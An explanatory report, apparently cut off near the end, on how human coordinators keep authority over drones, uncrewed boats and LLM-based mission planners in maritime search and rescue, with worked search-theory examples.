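# Human-in-the-loop search and rescue with autonomous boats, underwater vehicles and drones

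## Rescue teams of uncrewed vehicles, crewed vessels and human coordinators

Maritime search and rescue means finding people in distress at sea, giving them initial care and taking them to a place of safety. Coastguards, police forces, navies and volunteer lifeboat crews carry it out, and a rescue coordination centre ashore usually directs them. Their common reference is the International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue (IAMSAR) Manual, which the United Nations agencies for shipping (IMO) and civil aviation (ICAO) publish jointly.

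Rescue services are now adding drones (uncrewed aircraft), uncrewed surface vehicles (boats) and uncrewed underwater vehicles (submersibles) to these teams. The person who controls or supervises one or more of these vehicles is the operator.

Uncrewed vehicles are appealing partly because crewed boats and aircraft are scarce. The U.S. Coast Guard answered more than 15,000 maritime cases in fiscal year 2018, and according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), a boat station typically has two or three boats and an air station three aircraft. A long search therefore leaves a station less able to answer the next call. Drones could leave while the boat crew is still getting ready, but they also add decisions, some made by software and some by people far from the scene. Rescuers start with a partial account of what has happened, and some of it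 may be wrong. The central problem is how people keep effective authority over a team of crewed and uncrewed vehicles when its goals are only partly clear and events depart from the plan.

### From the alert to the end of the search

New Zealand's official guidance, NZSAR's *NZ's SAR Guidelines Overview* (2020), divides a search and rescue response into five stages: awareness, initial action, planning, operations and conclusion. Lifesavers in New South Wales use the same five, and their procedure, *Search and Rescue Stages*, allows for stages to overlap or be skipped. When people are in the water, a lifeboat may well leave before anyone has finished a search plan.

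Staff at the centre may learn of an emergency from a radio call, a distress beacon or a relative who expected someone home. They then place the case in one of three emergency phases: uncertainty, alert or distress. *SAR Operations Stages* (Cefali, 2023) describes uncertainty as a situation to monitor or investigate without moving any resources, and alert as one in which somebody is in difficulty but not in immediate danger. The American supplement to the IAMSAR Manual, which the U.S. Coast Guard distributes, describes a person in distress as one who almost certainly faces grave and imminent danger and needs help at once.

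Until February 2026, U.S. Coast Guard staff had to presume distress when they received certain forms of alert. The Coast Guard ended that rule in *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a message to the whole service, and told staff to weigh all the circumstances instead. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, presented the change as a move away from "reactive procedures". Decisions now depend more on how staff interpret limited early information, and misjudging the emergency phase could delay a launch.

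Much of that judgement falls to the mission coordinator. According to ICAO, a rescue centre normally assigns one to each incident, and this person plans the search, coordinates the vessels and aircraft on their way to it and may set the radio channels. An on-scene coordinator runs the search within a stated area. According to an unofficial digest of the *IAMSAR* manual, the first responder to arrive takes this role until the mission coordinator relieves them. The IMO says the on-scene coordinator also plans the search if they learn of the distress directly. Operators make narrower decisions, such as how to fly or steer a vehicle, where to aim its camera and when a low battery ends the task. But an operator watching a screen may be the first person to see a casualty, which changes the whole plan.

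An authority sometimes hands part of a search, such as the air search, to another authority. Under the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *National Search and Rescue Manual* (2025), the overall coordinator must then supply clear objectives, limits on the use of aircraft and vessels, time constraints and new intelligence. The other authority must accept or refuse the task, give operational reasons for a refusal, and report if it can no longer carry out a task it accepted. These rules were written for organisations, but much the same points arise when a vehicle takes over part of a search.

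A rescue operation continues after pickup until survivors reach a place of safety. This is somewhere their lives are no longer in danger, they can get food, shelter and medical care, and they can travel onward. A ship at sea can temporarily serve as a place of safety.

Stopping a search without finding the target is harder, and the mission coordinator does not always make the final decision. AMSA's *NATSAR Manual Amendment Schedule* (2026) distinguishes between a conclusion (the matter is resolved), a suspension (active searching stops while the target is still missing) and a pause (searchers intend to resume soon, for instance after nightfall or bad weather). In Australia, the mission coordinator recommends a suspension and the search and rescue authority above them must agree. The U.S. Coast Guard likewise lists mission coordinators separately from the officials who have authority to suspend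 an active search.

Before an Australian search is suspended, a review has to cover the starting assumptions, the drift calculations, the clues and how long the missing people could have survived. It also checks whether searchers covered their assigned areas, whether the probability of detection (the chance of finding a person who is in the area searched) was as high as planners wanted, and whether planners compensated for weather, navigation errors and mechanical trouble. That last check is harder with uncrewed vehicles, because a drone with salt on its lens can record a complete track over an area it didn't search properly. The authority then briefs the next of kin, and may warn them a day ahead. It considers reopening the case if significant new information arrives.

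### What each vehicle does well and badly

Small quadcopters, drones that hover on four rotors, can arrive quickly but cannot stay long. The best operational figures come from land. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) reported on a rescue team in Boulder County, Colorado, whose lighter quadcopters had a top speed of 72 km/h and a flight time of 25 to 30 minutes. If a casualty were 10 km offshore, the round trip would take almost 17 minutes even at top speed, leaving perhaps 8 to 13 minutes for searching. The team's larger model coped with sustained winds of up to 10 metres per second (a fresh breeze), but winds at sea are often stronger.

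Drones can also reach a search area more easily than they can see what is there. One night in November 2020, the Boulder team searched a mountainside for a missing hiker. From about 600 metres, the drone's thermal camera could not resolve detail in the cliffs, and a software altitude limit kept the drone 130 metres below the peak. Somebody sighted a possible victim near the drone, but the crew could not confirm the sighting from the air, and the hiker died.

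A fixed-wing drone generally stays up longer than a quadcopter of similar size and suits wide sweeps, but it cannot hover over what it finds. The U.S. Coast Guard has flown one, the ScanEagle, from its large cutters. According to the National Academies, it carries a video detection camera by day and a thermal camera at night. In 2020, they described a future rescue in which drones fly straight to the search area over land and sea, send live weather and video to the boat crew, and perhaps drop a float, a beacon or a radio, though small drones like these cannot lift a person out of the water.

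Uncrewed surface vehicles are often built for endurance rather than speed. The Saildrone Voyager, a 33-foot (10-metre) boat, can stay on station for long periods with radar, a camera, weather instruments and a receiver for the identity and position signals that ships broadcast. Its electric motor delivers 4 kilowatts, about as much as a five-horsepower outboard, so it cannot be relied on to reach a capsized boat quickly. Some uncrewed boats are faster, such as the Corsair, which carried out a rescue in 2026. A boat's camera sits much lower than a drone's, so waves can hide a swimmer's head from it.

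Underwater vehicles are either tethered or free-running. An operator on deck drives a tethered vehicle and gets pictures through the cable. In the Coast Guard, this operator is a diver, who reports much as they would on a dive. A free-running vehicle, typically torpedo-shaped, can map the seabed with sonar for hours without supervision. Both types can go beneath a hull or to the bottom, but they are not much help in finding someone afloat across miles of open water.

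The crew of a rescue vessel can pull a cold, exhausted person aboard, begin treatment and notice things no one thought to ask about. But crewed vessels are scarce, their crews tire, and they take time to arrive. The Coast Guard's benchmark is to be on scene within two hours of notification in every case, which is a long time in cold water. Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020) judged in *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* that full autonomy was possible for the search but not for the rescue, where people had to step in. A mixed team therefore makes sense mainly as a relay, in which a fast aircraft finds someone, an uncrewed boat stays with them and a crew brings them aboard.

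### How many people one drone needs

Uncrewed vehicles can still need several people to operate them. Ray and colleagues reviewed 114 incidents between April 2016 and December 2021 in which the Boulder team flew drones for searches, fires, police operations and evidence collection, and they described seven roles. An air group supervisor agrees the plan with the incident's commanders, and a flight controller turns it into assignments. The pilot flies the aircraft, a visual observer keeps it in sight, a scribe logs flights and batteries, one specialist looks after the equipment and another reviews the images. One person can hold several roles, and some roles serve several aircraft. Even so, a search often needed one person to fly and another only to watch the video.

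Automation did little to reduce the size of the crew. The aircraft could fly back-and-forth "lawnmower" patterns and preset waypoints, but pilots rarely used either in searches. Setting them up took too long, and a rigid grid covers a ditch, where someone may be sheltering, no more thoroughly than the empty field beside it. Variations in ground height were another obstacle. Pilots often used the automatic modes to collect evidence, where the goal is full coverage.

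These records come from one inland team using the commercial drones of the time, and they are now dated. Some of the problems would be smaller at sea, which has no ridges and is better suited to regular search patterns. The need for a second observer is harder to dismiss. Ray and colleagues concluded that if a single aircraft needs several people, a rescue service cannot buy ten and expect the same crew to manage them.

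### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The word "autonomous" is used broadly in this field. The National Academies distinguish three kinds of control. Under remote control, a human operator fully controls the vehicle. An automated vehicle follows programmed rules, and a person decides whatever the rules do not cover. In an autonomous system, software works out several courses of action and selects one, within objectives that people have set. These distinctions are less clear in practice because one vehicle can combine all three.

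With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it takes a given action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Either arrangement can be used with simple or sophisticated software. For example, a crude automatic release can wait for approval, while a sophisticated route planner can run with a person only supervising it.

The label therefore applies to an action rather than a vehicle. For example, pilots flew the Boulder team's quadcopters by hand, but each had a return-to-home function that would start when the pilot requested it, when the battery ran critically low, or when the connection failed. In the first case, a person gives the order. In the second, the aircraft acts by itself while the pilot watches. In the third, nobody is on the loop because the pilot can no longer reach the aircraft.

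### The Great Lakes evaluation of 2026

The U.S. Coast Guard put six Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. According to Saildrone, they were part of a $15.5 million contract, signed in March, for 16 of the boats across the Great Lakes and the Northeast.

Rescue was one of several purposes, and the boats supported it indirectly. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) lists four uses. The boats measured wind, waves, water temperature and air pressure, so that rescue crews could know the conditions offshore before leaving the pier. They helped watchkeepers learn normal traffic patterns, which makes a drifting vessel easier to notice. They monitored the maritime border with Canada for fisheries enforcement, and they took over routine observation so that crews stayed free to launch. Nearly all of this belongs to the awareness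 stage. MarineLink's account gives no figures for people found or minutes saved, so the season is evidence that a rescue service can operate such boats for months, but not yet that they improve rescues. The Coast Guard plans another test period in spring 2027.

The sources leave some doubt about who was steering the boats. In May, *Coast Guard Great Lakes District set to use autonomous sail drones* (Lauofo, 2026) described boats with collision-avoidance AI and operators who monitored them around the clock and could take manual control if needed, which is a human-on-the-loop arrangement. In November, MarineLink reported that every boat was "remotely piloted 24/7" from control centres in three time zones, which sounds like remote control. Both descriptions may be true of different actions, or practice may have changed over the summer. The difference matters because piloting a boat and watching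 one are different jobs, in which people make different mistakes. The accounts of the propulsion also differ, though this hardly matters. The U.S. Coast Guard corrected the May release from wind and solar power to mainly hybrid-electric drive with help from the wind, while the November account again gives wind as the main source.

### An invented mission: two people missing from a capsized boat

In an invented example that will recur, a small boat has capsized off the coast and two people are missing. The responding team has a fixed-wing drone, two quadcopters, one uncrewed surface vehicle, one underwater vehicle and a crewed lifeboat. The mission coordinator is ashore, the lifeboat's skipper acts as on-scene coordinator, and operators oversee the uncrewed vehicles. Research groups have assembled similar mixes of vehicles, for instance at WARA-PS, a Swedish research arena for public safety.

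One plausible way to run it uses every form of control at once:

| Action | Form of control | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone flies parallel search lines | Automated | On the loop: watches and can redirect it |
| Quadcopter hovers over a floating object | Remote control | Flies it by hand |
| Surface vehicle avoids drifting wreckage | Autonomous: software compares routes and selects one | On the loop: can take the helm |
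| Quadcopter drops a float beside a swimmer | Automated release | In the loop: nothing falls without approval |
| Underwater vehicle follows a preset sonar track near the hull | Automated | On the loop, for as long as the connection lasts |

The lifeboat crew lift people out of the water. The mission coordinator decides where to search next and, if the search fails, whether to recommend suspending it. When the alert arrives, the coordinator knows only that a boat has capsized and two people are missing. The coordinator does not yet know whether they were wearing lifejackets, when the boat capsized, or whether they are still with it.

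## Defining a mission when information is missing

A mission definition is the set of goals, limits, priorities and stopping conditions that people or software use to decide what each vehicle should do. At the start of a rescue, it is always incomplete. The Cranston Inquiry (2026) examined the night of 23 to 24 November 2021, when more than 30 people died trying to cross the English Channel from France in a small boat. The number aboard is still uncertain more than four years later, so a coordinator working that night could not have known when the last person was out of the water. GDN Online reported the inquiry's figure as at least 33, but one of the two survivors said there had been more.

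The condition of the callers was just as unclear. According to The Independent, a "widely held belief" in HM Coastguard that people calling from small boats exaggerated their danger led staff to underestimate the emergency. Everyone aboard was in the water within 15 minutes of the last distress call, at 3:17 a.m., and the inquiry found that the coastguard ended its search too early. Rescues of this kind also overlap. The UK Government's *Cranston Inquiry Report*, an interim response from July 2026, refers to "multiple interconnected incidents". When several similar boats are in the water, the one rescuers find may not be the one the call came from.

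Police searches on land start from similarly unreliable information. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers had learned to distrust witnesses on the colour of clothing, because people confuse green with blue and purple with red. Commanders revised their plans after each debrief and sometimes moved the last known point around which they had drawn the search area.

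### Four kinds of gap

Most of the missing information in these cases was factual: how many people there were, where they were, and what condition they were in. Nobody can supply these facts in advance, because the search is meant to find them. But a mission definition can also have gaps unrelated to darkness or unreliable witnesses, and people can address those before launch.

Some constraints go unstated because any crew would know them. A coordinator doesn't need to tell a lifeboat skipper to be careful with the propeller near a swimmer, but an uncrewed boat has only the limits that somebody wrote down. "Go to the casualties" is an incomplete instruction even for people, because a crewed approach can also go wrong. *Partial collapse of an inflatable migrant boat* (2026), the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's report on a death in the Channel on 9 September 2025, analyses the rescue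 vessel's first approach together with the crowd's response and the migrant boat's collapse.

Priorities can be undefined too. If two swimmers are missing and a quadcopter finds one, it can stay overhead or search for the other. Both are legitimate goals, so someone with authority has to choose between them, ideally before the battery runs low.

Finally, the mission definition may lack a stopping condition, either for one vehicle's task or for the whole search. Software needs a condition it can check, and it can't check "until everyone is found" when nobody knows how many people there were to find.

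### "Search the bay and help anyone you find"

If the mission coordinator in the hypothetical capsize gave this order, the lifeboat's skipper would understand it well enough, but software that took it literally could misinterpret nearly every word.

The system might interpret "the bay" as the area with that label on the chart and turn the fixed-wing drone round at the headland, while the current carries both people past it. It might count the bay as searched after one pass, even if the pictures were poor. Because "anyone" includes a paddleboarder who isn't in trouble, a quadcopter could drop its only float there. The system might respond to "help" by sending the surface vehicle straight at a swimmer holding on to the hull, who may then let go to reach the vehicle.

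"Find" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what should happen after the first success. In a river-rescue use case from *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020), one drone finds the victim, and the person commanding the drones confirms the find and then recalls all the other drones. This is sensible under the use case's stated precondition that one victim is in the search area. If two people were missing, the same sequence would end the search before the second was found.

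A better order states separately what the team wants, what no vehicle may do, what happens if nobody intervenes, and what only a person may decide. The mission is invented, including its distances and times.

| Part of the order | Rewritten content |
|---|---|
| Goals | Find both missing people. Keep each in view until the lifeboat crew has them aboard. Start at the hull, then cover the drift area drawn by the mission coordinator, including the water beyond the headland. |
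| Hard limits | No uncrewed boat within 30 metres of a person in the water while its propeller is turning. No drone in the helicopter's airspace. No float released without approval. |
| Defaults | After a find, one drone stays and the others keep searching. A finished search pattern does not end the search. If an operator does not answer within 60 seconds, the drone holds its position and keeps filming. |
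| Questions for a person | Is this one of the two missing people? Should the drone drop its float? Which casualty should the lifeboat reach first? Has the number missing changed? Should the search be suspended? |

Choosing the row for each item is the hard part. The 30-metre rule protects swimmers from the propeller, but it also stops the boat from coming close enough to give an exhausted person something to hold. An operator could waive the rule if it were a default, but not if it were a hard limit, even when waiving it was the only way to save someone.

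Research from the University of Notre Dame gives two answers to whether a drone may use up its battery reserve during a mission. Agrawal and colleagues described an idea for man-overboard searches that came out of discussions with the US Navy. If a floating drone had found someone and no other help was near, the system would switch off its automatic return. The drone would stay until its battery died, then land on the water and serve as a beacon. Five years later, *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) included the battery reserve in a "safety envelope" of limits that no autonomous behaviour may break, whatever the mission's aims. That system was designed around searches on land, where a drone that runs out of power could hit something as it falls. Either rule can be right, but a team at sea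 has to know which one its drones follow.

### Notre Dame's method for finding where people come in

The 2020 work by Agrawal and colleagues provides a systematic method for finding such questions before a mission. They developed it with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, and drew on five use cases, including river rescue, defibrillator delivery and man overboard. The method consists of a vocabulary for modelling how people and drones interact and a list of 17 "probing questions" for the people who will use the system.

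The vocabulary (a meta-model, in software engineering terms) starts with roles, which are behaviours such as searching, tracking or delivering. A role contains autonomous decisions. Each decision uses information from a shared knowledge base, depends on permissions, and produces a rationale that the system can later turn into an explanation. People can act on the system in three ways. They can provide information, such as that victims tend to get trapped against fallen trees on a river's outer bank. They can change a permission, for example so that a drone must ask before it starts tracking somebody. They can also issue a command, such as assigning a particular drone to the victim.

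Adding information leaves more to the software than giving an order does. If the lifeboat's crew report a lifejacket near the rocks, the drones may rearrange their search in a way nobody expected, whereas a quadcopter goes to the rocks if the operator orders it there.

The probing questions cover four subjects: sharing information, feedback and commands, explanations, and raising or lowering autonomy. Each group starts with a question to identify a point of interaction, and most of the others fill in the details. For example, the question of when a person should intervene is followed by questions about what triggers the intervention, what information it should contain and how the drone should respond. Designers use the answers to draw a model of that single interaction, and then a diagram of the order of events.

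In one worked example, a drone is tracking a victim when its battery runs low. The designer asks where drones act autonomously, and finds that this one looks for a replacement before flying home. Further questions about information and constraints establish that it needs the locations of all the drones, and that a replacement must hold certain permissions. The designer also asks when people should intervene, and learns that responders want the right to overrule the choice. The finished diagram therefore has the first drone stop looking for a replacement when a person assigns a second drone. A designer could easily have left this step out, and two drones might then turn up, leaving a gap in the search somewhere else.

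For the capsized boat, these questions would uncover many unknown facts and unstated constraints. One directly covers limits arising from safety, ethics, regulation or trust. The questions are less help with the other gaps, because none of the 17 directly covers which goal takes priority in a conflict or when the search should end. The meta-model also doesn't represent the people involved, so it can record that somebody may change a permission, but not whether that is the operator, the on-scene coordinator or the mission coordinator. A team working at sea would need to add this, because these roles may be held by three people in three places.

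The evidence for the method is thin. The questions were applied retrospectively to a building fire, using notes from earlier brainstorming with the firefighters, and the resulting models were not built into working drones. This showed that the vocabulary can describe a second kind of emergency, but not that it finds more gaps than a good conversation with the fire crew would.

### From a spoken order to a plan

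Coordinators give spoken orders during a mission, weeks after any design workshop. Several groups now turn these orders into plans using language models, which are software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Speech recognition transcribes the order, and the model identifies what the speaker wants done, where and with which vehicles, then splits this into tasks. The plan may be program code or a task specification tree, which sets the sequence and conditions of the actions.

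NAMUR is a Danish research project that applies this to search and rescue and firefighting. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype with five agents, each a language model with its own job. Suppose the operator responding to the capsize tells the prototype to search around the hull with both quadcopters and bring them back at 18:00.

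The coordinator agent receives the order, infers the intention and divides the work. The spatial agent gets the hull's coordinates from a digital map that also has the live positions of the drones and any tracked responders. The swarm agent picks available drones and prepares their movements. The events agent keeps the 18:00 return on its schedule. Afterwards, a summariser agent writes and stores a short account of what the drones did, so that the system can work out what "it" is if the operator later says "move it closer".

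The agents call deterministic tools, programs that always give the same output for the same input, instead of calculating routes themselves. One of these tools plans search coverage. This prevents a language model from making up a flight path, but the model can still give the tool the wrong coordinates and get back a well-planned route around the wrong object. As a last check, the operator previews every movement request from the swarm agent and must approve it before the commands go to the drones' control software.

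The team has demonstrated the prototype controlling ground vehicles and drones live. However, the position paper reports no success rates, response times or error counts, and bases its case for the architecture on design reasoning and earlier work with emergency services. None of the five agents is responsible for asking about information missing from an order.

### Propose and confirm

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a design of this type in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. Their system first turns speech and marks on an image into a form with fields for task type, target, priority, constraints and area. It then consults a written knowledge base on the drones' performance and standard search tactics, assigns and orders the tasks, and generates code.

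The operator sees a proposed plan in three layers: a plain summary, the model's reasoning if they ask for it, and the code. Nothing runs until they confirm the plan. If they reject it, their objection becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan.

Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Three drones had to map obstacles, find survivors and relay communications. A trial failed if a drone collided with something, lost its link or flew into a dangerous wind zone.

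| Method | Missions that succeeded | Survivors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without the knowledge base or worked examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s |
| Full system, but the first plan runs without approval | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s |
| Full system with approval | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s |

Approval added 76 seconds on average but raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, so the delay seems worthwhile. Half of the failures without approval came from wind zones that appeared after the mission had begun. An operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid that part of the map.

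The comparison with manual control is less useful because it required writing Python, which rescue services don't ask of drone pilots during an emergency. The effect of approval on workload is also unclear. The results table gives a lower workload score with approval (28.3) than without it (42.8), but according to the text, approval increased the burden from 28.3 to 42.8.

The larger gain, from 11 to 62 per cent, came before any human approval. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model on its own missed unstated constraints, such as the need to map an area before flying low through it. Writing these constraints down made a great difference. The model, Qwen-14B-Chat, is small and now old, so a current one might well infer more of them unaided.

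*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which goals and rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "not before". Software derives every permitted order of tasks from these formulas, a language model fills in the steps, and an operator checks them. In a trial on a 16-by-14-metre model of an industrial plant, the rules put casualties first, then large fires, then small fires and a leaking tank. The method can handle undefined priorities only if someone has ranked the goals beforehand.

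In the group's simulations, removing the human check cut the plan quality score, which measures closeness to experts' answers, from 9.8 to 5.9. Removing the store of background knowledge cut it to 5.4. Both experiments used simulated or miniature land sites, without waves or drifting casualties, but the results are still good reason for a rescue service to write down what its crews know as well as have a person approve plans.

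### What an approver can miss

The results show that people catch bad routes and add facts the software lacks. This partly supports the argument that gaps in the original order matter little if a person approves every plan, because a competent operator will catch whatever the software got wrong.

When an order omits something, the operator may see nothing on the screen to object to. For the order to the quadcopters, the preview could show two correct routes around the correct hull and a return at 18:00, even though the order contained no exception for a drone that is watching over a casualty at 17:59. NAMUR's operator might get a second chance to catch the omission if the return comes up for confirmation at that time, but would have to remember which drone was over a person.

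Neither experiment measured whether people notice when a mission definition leaves out something important. Ji and colleagues fixed the goals and failure conditions in advance, so their operators checked plans against a complete list. A direct test would be to omit something important from the definition and count how many approvers ask about it.

In the volunteer study by Chen and colleagues, the three participants with relevant expertise intervened more often than the 15 without it (1.1 times on average, against 0.3) and ended up with better plans (9.8 against 9.0). With only three experts, this is only a hint, but it makes sense if approvers find omissions by comparing the plan with one in their own heads, because a novice has no such plan. An expert's mental plan can also be wrong. Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, in *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*, give the example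 of an operator who assumes that image recognition trained in clear daylight works equally well in poor visibility. That operator could approve a search in fog and believe the area was covered. This problem exists even with a single vehicle, although the limits of human supervision get worse with more.

Part of the remedy is for the proposal to show which information is missing. If it includes the line "Stopping condition: none given", the operator can see the gap and respond to it. The fields that Ji and colleagues list don't include a stopping condition, but one would be easy to add. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues recommend that when a plan changes, the display should show what changed, what triggered the change and what remains uncertain.

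Software can also have rules for when to ask a person. In the system by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, drones assign probabilities to five search strategies, such as following trails or waterways. If one strategy is clearly the most probable, the drones need a person's approval to switch away from it. If several are about equally probable, the drones may switch among them but must notify the operator. Separate language-model "advocates" review plans for safety, ethics and regulation. If drones must cross protected airspace to reach a possible capsized boat, the regulatory advocate might object to the flight while the ethical one supports it. If they cannot agree, the operator decides. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting goals because the operator sees the conflict as well as the plan.

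The developers ran this system only in simulation, set many of its probabilities by judgement, and planned to deploy it in the field in autumn 2025. Each stage that used the language model, GPT-4o, took 30 to 45 seconds. Five such stages in a row would take roughly two and a half to four minutes, a long time for someone in cold water, though newer models may be quicker. The model also gave contradictory answers when asked twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one.

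Blank fields and rules for asking both work only if someone has foreseen what kind of information might be missing. For example, a strategy outside the list of five has no probability. In the capsize, a form with fields for the number of people missing and the source of that number might prompt the coordinator to ask whether the caller had counted or guessed. Without those fields, the plan would be for two people, and the operator could check every line without learning about a third.

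## Dividing the search and assigning the tasks

Even when the mission definition is incomplete, the mission coordinator has to decide how much searching each stretch of water should get and which vehicle should do it. Mathematicians have worked on dividing a search since the Second World War. Assigning tasks within a mixed team of people and machines is a newer problem, which the Swedish research arena WARA-PS has worked on using vehicles much like those in the invented capsize.

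### Splitting two hours between two zones

Search theory began in 1942, when a U.S. Navy research group wanted better ways to find German submarines in the Atlantic. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) describes how Bernard Koopman, a member of the group, worked out the best way to divide a limited amount of searching. His method needs a map of where the missing person could be and an estimate of how well searchers would see them there.

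The probability of containment is the chance that the missing person is inside a given zone. In the capsize, the coordinator might give 0.6 to zone A, which covers the 8 km² around the hull, and 0.4 to zone B, which covers 16 km² beyond the headland. For now, suppose the two missing people are together and barely moving.

The sweep width, W, measures how well a sensor finds a particular object in particular conditions. Koopman imagined a searcher passing through identical objects scattered evenly over a large area. W is the number of objects the searcher detects per hour, divided by the number in each square kilometre and then by the searcher's speed. If there are ten lifejackets in each square kilometre and a drone flying at 72 km/h spots 72 of them in an hour, its sweep width is 0.1 km, or 100 metres. The camera may film a strip twice that wide, because the drone misses some of the lifejackets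 it flies over.

This drone effectively sweeps 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 km² an hour, so two hours give the coordinator 14.4 km² of search effort to spend. Coverage, C, is the effort spent in a zone divided by the size of the zone:

C = Wvt / A

Here v is the speed, t is the time spent searching and A is the area of whichever zone the drone is in. The random-search formula then converts coverage into the probability of detection (POD):

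POD = 1 − e^(−C)

At a coverage of 1, the formula gives 63 per cent, because some sweeps overlap and others leave gaps. It assumes that the searcher spreads the effort evenly, that the person stays in the zone and that W is right. Despite the formula's name, a drone wandering at random could do worse, because it could leave large holes. For a well-flown pattern of parallel lines, the formula's figure is usually too low. Koopman's model of human eyesight gives 79 per cent for such a pattern at the same coverage, and an imaginary sensor that never misses anything within its range gives 100 per cent.

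To get the chance of success, multiply each zone's probability of containment by its probability of detection and add the results. Here are three ways to spend the two hours, ignoring the flight between zones:

| Plan | Effort in zone A | Effort in zone B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 4.8 km² | 9.6 km² | 0.45 |
| Everything in zone A | 14.4 km² | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best split | 10.7 km² | 3.7 km² | 0.53 |

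Zone A is more likely to contain the people and is half the size of zone B, so the first square kilometre searched there adds three times as much to the chance of finding them. This advantage shrinks as the drone covers more of the likely water. After about 73 minutes in zone A, another minute of searching adds the same chance in either zone. From then on, the coordinator should raise the coverage of both at the same rate, which gives zone B 31 of the remaining 47 minutes. This order gives the drone the highest possible chance of having found the people by any point in the flight, so it is still the best plan if fog ends the search early.

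If the drone finds nobody, the coordinator needs to revise the map. Zone A started at 0.6, and the drone had a 74 per cent chance of finding the people if they were there, so 0.16 remains. Zone B had a much lighter search, so 0.32 of its 0.4 remains. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.33 for zone A and 0.67 for zone B. The people are now twice as likely to be in zone B, but it is also twice as large, so the probability per square kilometre is the same in both zones. The next search should therefore cover both evenly. A coordinator going by instinct might instead give up on zone A or send the drone back to the hull.

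A simple search plan can be nearly as effective as the ideal one. If the likely positions form a bell-shaped cloud around one point, Koopman's ideal plan searches hardest in the middle and gradually less towards the edge, which no crew could fly exactly. Frost and Stone cite a proof that covering a single, well-chosen rectangle evenly comes within 3 per cent of the ideal chance of success. Coordinators can therefore give orders that a crew or an autopilot can follow.

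All of this maximises the chance of finding the people, but not necessarily of finding them alive. Anyone in zone A may have the hull to hold on to, while anyone in zone B is probably immersed and getting cold. Frost and Stone describe algorithms from 1981 that maximise the chance of finding a survivor. Under these, searchers may first go to an area where people are less likely to be but would be in more danger, which can lower the overall chance of finding them. The mission coordinator should choose between these goals explicitly, because a planning program will optimise whichever one its designers built in.

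### Wrong sweep widths and moving people

The sweep width depends on features of the object such as its size and colour, on the sensor, and on conditions such as visibility and waves. Suppose that glare halves it to 50 metres and nobody notices. The split between the zones is still nearly right, with a 0.34 probability of success compared with 0.36 for the best possible plan, but the coordinator believes the probability was 0.53. After the search fails, the coordinator's map puts the probability that the people are in zone A at 0.33 when it should be 0.46, so the drone leaves the hull too soon. When officials review whether to suspend the whole search, the same mistake makes it look more thorough than it was.

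Good estimates of sweep width come mainly from field trials. *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023) notes that these trials can be extremely expensive, and that most British search teams are run by small volunteer charities with annual incomes below £1 million. The project proposed simulated trials for drones instead. It started with maritime helicopters, whose sweep widths are already known, and planned real drone flights later to check the predictions.

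Until a service has tested its drone over its own waters, it can run the plan with a low and a high sweep width and see whether the orders change. With a sweep width of either 50 or 100 metres, the drone should spend at least the first 73 minutes in zone A, so the coordinator can launch it at once and decide during the flight what it should do after that.

Drift can be a bigger problem, because a one-knot current carries a person 3.7 km in two hours, and zone A, if square, is only 2.8 km across. By the end of the flight, someone who started near the hull may have left the zone, or moved from a strip the drone hadn't reached into one it had already searched. If the two people have separated, searchers need a separate map for each, since a person in a lifejacket may drift differently from one clinging to wreckage.

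Planners simulate many paths along which a missing person might drift. *Evaluating UAV Path Planning Algorithms for Realistic Maritime Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) represented each missing person as a cloud of 10,000 drifting particles and placed the clouds 10, 20 or 30 km out to sea. The longer the drone took to arrive, the more each cloud had spread, so a slow launch both delays the search and enlarges the area to be searched.

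The best operational evidence for planning searches by calculation comes from the U.S. Navy's hunts for Soviet submarines in the 1970s. Frost and Stone report that, by one measure of success, 73 per cent of 48 computer-planned searches succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of 157 planned by hand. The program could allow for the target's movement and for earlier searches that had found nothing. Submarine crews choose where to go and survivors mostly don't, so these percentages don't apply to rescue, but both kinds of search have to deal with moving targets and failed searches.

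Rescue centres now have planning software, and staff need practice to use it well. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025) told search planners and mission coordinators to do their required drift exercises in version 3.0 of its planning system, SAROPS, although at the time they could use only version 2.5 on real cases. An exercise teaches staff how the program responds to a wrong starting position, which is useful when a caller may have guessed the position.

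### Turning the plan into a tree

WARA-PS is part of WASP, a large research programme on AI, autonomous systems and software. Its main test site is at Gränsö, near the Baltic town of Västervik, where universities, companies such as Saab, and volunteers from the Swedish Sea Rescue Society bring their boats, drones and underwater vehicles. WASP's *WARA Public Safety* lists "handling unforeseen events" among the concerns guiding the research.

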